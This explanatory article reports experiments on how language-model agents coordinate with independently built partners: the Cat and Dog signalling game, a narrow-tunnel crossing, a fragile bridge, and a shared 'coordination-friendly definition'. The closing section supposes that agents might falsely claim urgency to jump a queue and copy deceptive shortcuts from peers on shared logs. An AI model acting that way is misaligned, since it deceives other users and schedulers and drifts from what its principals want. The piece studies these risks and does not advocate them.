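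This way of testing comes from a 2020 paper by Hengyuan Hu, Lerer, Peysakhovich and Jakob Foerster on a training method called Other-Play. Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulated drivers learned from a few observations of the group they were joining, but Other-Play is for agents that have no such observations. It trains an agent to do well even if its partner has swapped any labels that can be swapped without changing the game, so the agent cannot rely on an arbitrary code.

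The Cat and Dog game shows the difference. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. The two share every reward:

- Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off, for free.
- She can remove the wall, which costs 5 but lets Bob see the animal.
- She can end the game for a reward of 1.
- If she doesn't end it, Bob can guess, for 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or decline for 0.5.

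With an agreed code, such as "light on means cat", they score 10 every time. But the opposite code works just as well. If Alice uses the light and Bob guesses, and the chance that he reads it as she intends is *q*, they can expect

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10.

Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, so using the light is better only if *q* is above 75%. A stranger is equally likely to use either code, so *q* is 50% and the light's expected score is 0. Alice should therefore remove the wall. Other-Play gives the same answer, because an agent that trains with swapped labels learns that the light has an expected score of 0.

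### The "natural" convention

Hayler and colleagues told their agents that they would face independently built partners and asked them to do well with them. Most still used the light. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then decided that "light on" usually means the first option, cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the "natural convention" to be that the light meant dog, and guessed wrong.

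Some agents tried alphabetical order, which Schelling's players had used successfully, but they applied it differently, so an option that seemed obvious to one agent might not be obvious to its partner. Many put cat before dog and on before off, so the light being on meant cat, although "off" comes first in the alphabet. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". In German the order of the animals reverses, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

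Even the models' default choices were unstable. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall in about 75% of games, but in only about 5% when the prompt added that Bob was an identical copy. With that prompt, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

Stronger models were not reliably better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so at most 11% of the time. More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5, which removed the wall in none of its games at the lowest reasoning setting and in 74% at the highest. More reasoning hurt GPT-5 mini, whose average score fell from 3.2 to 0.9, apparently because it had more chances to imagine a shared convention.

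A second cue can also spoil a focal point. In another game, two agents had to choose the same lever. One lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a different one had a big red arrow. Either cue alone would have worked, but with both present, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff.

### The narrow tunnel

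Hayler and colleagues based another game on a July 2024 video of two Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and have to swap places. The middle tile has room for only one. If both try to enter it, neither moves. Each turn subtracts a point except the one that completes the swap, so the quickest crossing takes six turns and scores −5. This requires one agent to wait beside the narrow tile while the other passes.

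Copies of the same language model did fairly well when they chose each move as the game went on. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −5.6 and never fell to −20, the researchers' threshold for failure. GPT-5.2 averaged −8.9 and failed in 2% of games. These agents could detect that they were stuck and try something else.

The researchers also had models write a complete program for both players in advance, then paired programs in different ways. The table shows average scores. The definition in the last column is a short text on good coordination that every model received.

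| Model | One program plays both sides | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models | Different models, with the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −5.0 | −5.0 | −17.0 | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.3 | −5.7 | −13.3 | −7.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.2 | −5.2 | −17.1 | −19.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −36.8 | −36.8 | −26.9 | −17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −5.0 | −68.3 | −34.8 | −29.2 |

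Every Claude program crossed perfectly when paired with a copy of itself. But when the researchers put six of the programs into three mixed pairs, two of the pairs got stuck, apparently for the full 100 turns. The same model had written different rules on different occasions. A developer who tested each program only against itself would have missed the problem.

The reasons given in the programs explain the failures. In one program, Claude makes the agent heading right wait and calls this a natural convention. In another, GPT-5.2 gives the agent heading right priority. Each tie-breaker is sound on its own, but the two programs always fail together. If Claude's agent is heading right and GPT-5.2's is heading left, both wait. If they start at the other ends, both try to enter the narrow tile and neither can.

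A rule that needs no agreement about roles may be slower but safer. In a related game, two agents have to cross a fragile bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, with a penalty of 1,000 points. Grok's programs assigned a leader in advance and scored −9 with themselves, but averaged −173 with other models' programs. One of GPT-5.2's programs used randomised backoff, as computers on an Ethernet cable do, until only one agent stepped on. GPT-5.2's programs scored −13 with themselves and −24 with other models' programs. The second score was the best of the five models, but there were too few programs to be sure that backoff was the reason.

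### What a shared definition changed

Hayler and colleagues wrote a text they called a coordination-friendly definition. In it, they ask the agent to check whether its plan depends on a signal that could equally well mean the opposite, or on roles that could be swapped. If so, the agent should choose a different plan.

This text solved Cat and Dog for agents that chose each move as they went. In a test with four models, every pairing removed the wall and scored 5 in every game. Without the text, the pairings averaged about 3.3. With worked examples of good coordination from other games instead, they averaged about 4.3, although with only five games per pairing that gain could be due to chance. The agents seem to have found a stated principle easier to apply than one they had to infer.

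The definition made agents too cautious when they had time to develop a code. In a ten-round version of the game, a pair could try a signal, see the result and reuse the signal in later rounds. Without the definition, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both scored exactly 50, because Alice gave up points to reveal the answer in every round.

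On the fragile bridge, the definition replaced collapses with standoffs. Copies of Grok failed more often with it, in 30% of games instead of 14%, because each waited for the other to step on first. Their average score still rose from −150 to −16, because a collapse is penalized far more than waiting. That tradeoff is good when a collision does serious harm, but it would be bad for agents sharing a request queue.

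In the tunnel, it helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini work with other models' programs, but not Grok. Part of the difficulty is that the definition excludes "right goes first" because that role assignment could be flipped, yet the agents cannot get through without some such assignment. A text for peers that share a resource should tell them to avoid private tie-breakers and then give them a common one.

The researchers also had a language model write and improve definitions, keeping those that raised cross-play scores. The best one was about two thirds shorter than the handwritten text and told agents to prefer actions that would still make sense if the partner read the situation differently. It helped Grok more than the handwritten text did, but gains for other models were modest.

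### Who could write the shared text

Hayler and colleagues assume that independent developers can agree on a definition. A text from one developer applies only to its own models, and agents fail in cross-play because each side follows its own rule. A standards body like the IETF could publish a definition for a method used everywhere, such as how to retry after a refusal. The operator of a particular server, repository or road is better placed to publish one for that resource, because every agent that uses it can read the operator's instructions. The operator also knows which differences between agents are visible, so it could give a rule that no general text could, such as that the agent heading east goes first.

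Two agents have little reason to argue over an arbitrary rule that puts each of them first about half the time. A rule that favours paying customers or large fleets would give them more reason to argue, and who writes the rule would then matter much more.

Developers already publish general guidance for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) asks it to treat the agents it works with as colleagues, with courtesy and reasonable good faith, while staying on guard. Claude should treat instructions from an agent that isn't one of its principals as information, not orders. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) similarly gives no authority by default to instructions in tool outputs or quoted text, where another agent's requests often appear. Under either document, an agent need not yield just because a peer tells it to. But neither document provides a tie-breaker, so two courteous agents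 can still each wait for the other to go first.

### Whether queue-jumping could spread

Agents might also learn bad practice from each other, though it would spread differently from the shared letter in the naming game. In that game an agent gains by matching its partner, so the letter is a convention in Lewis's sense. But an agent that falsely claims urgency to jump a queue gains most while the others stay honest. False claims could still spread if agents copy shortcuts they see succeed.

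Many schedulers don't show one customer's requests to another, so the agents using them can't copy how others got ahead. Copying is a greater risk in a team that shares a log or message board, where each agent can read what the others did. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not go along when the agents around it, including copies of itself, drift towards deception or away from what their principals want.
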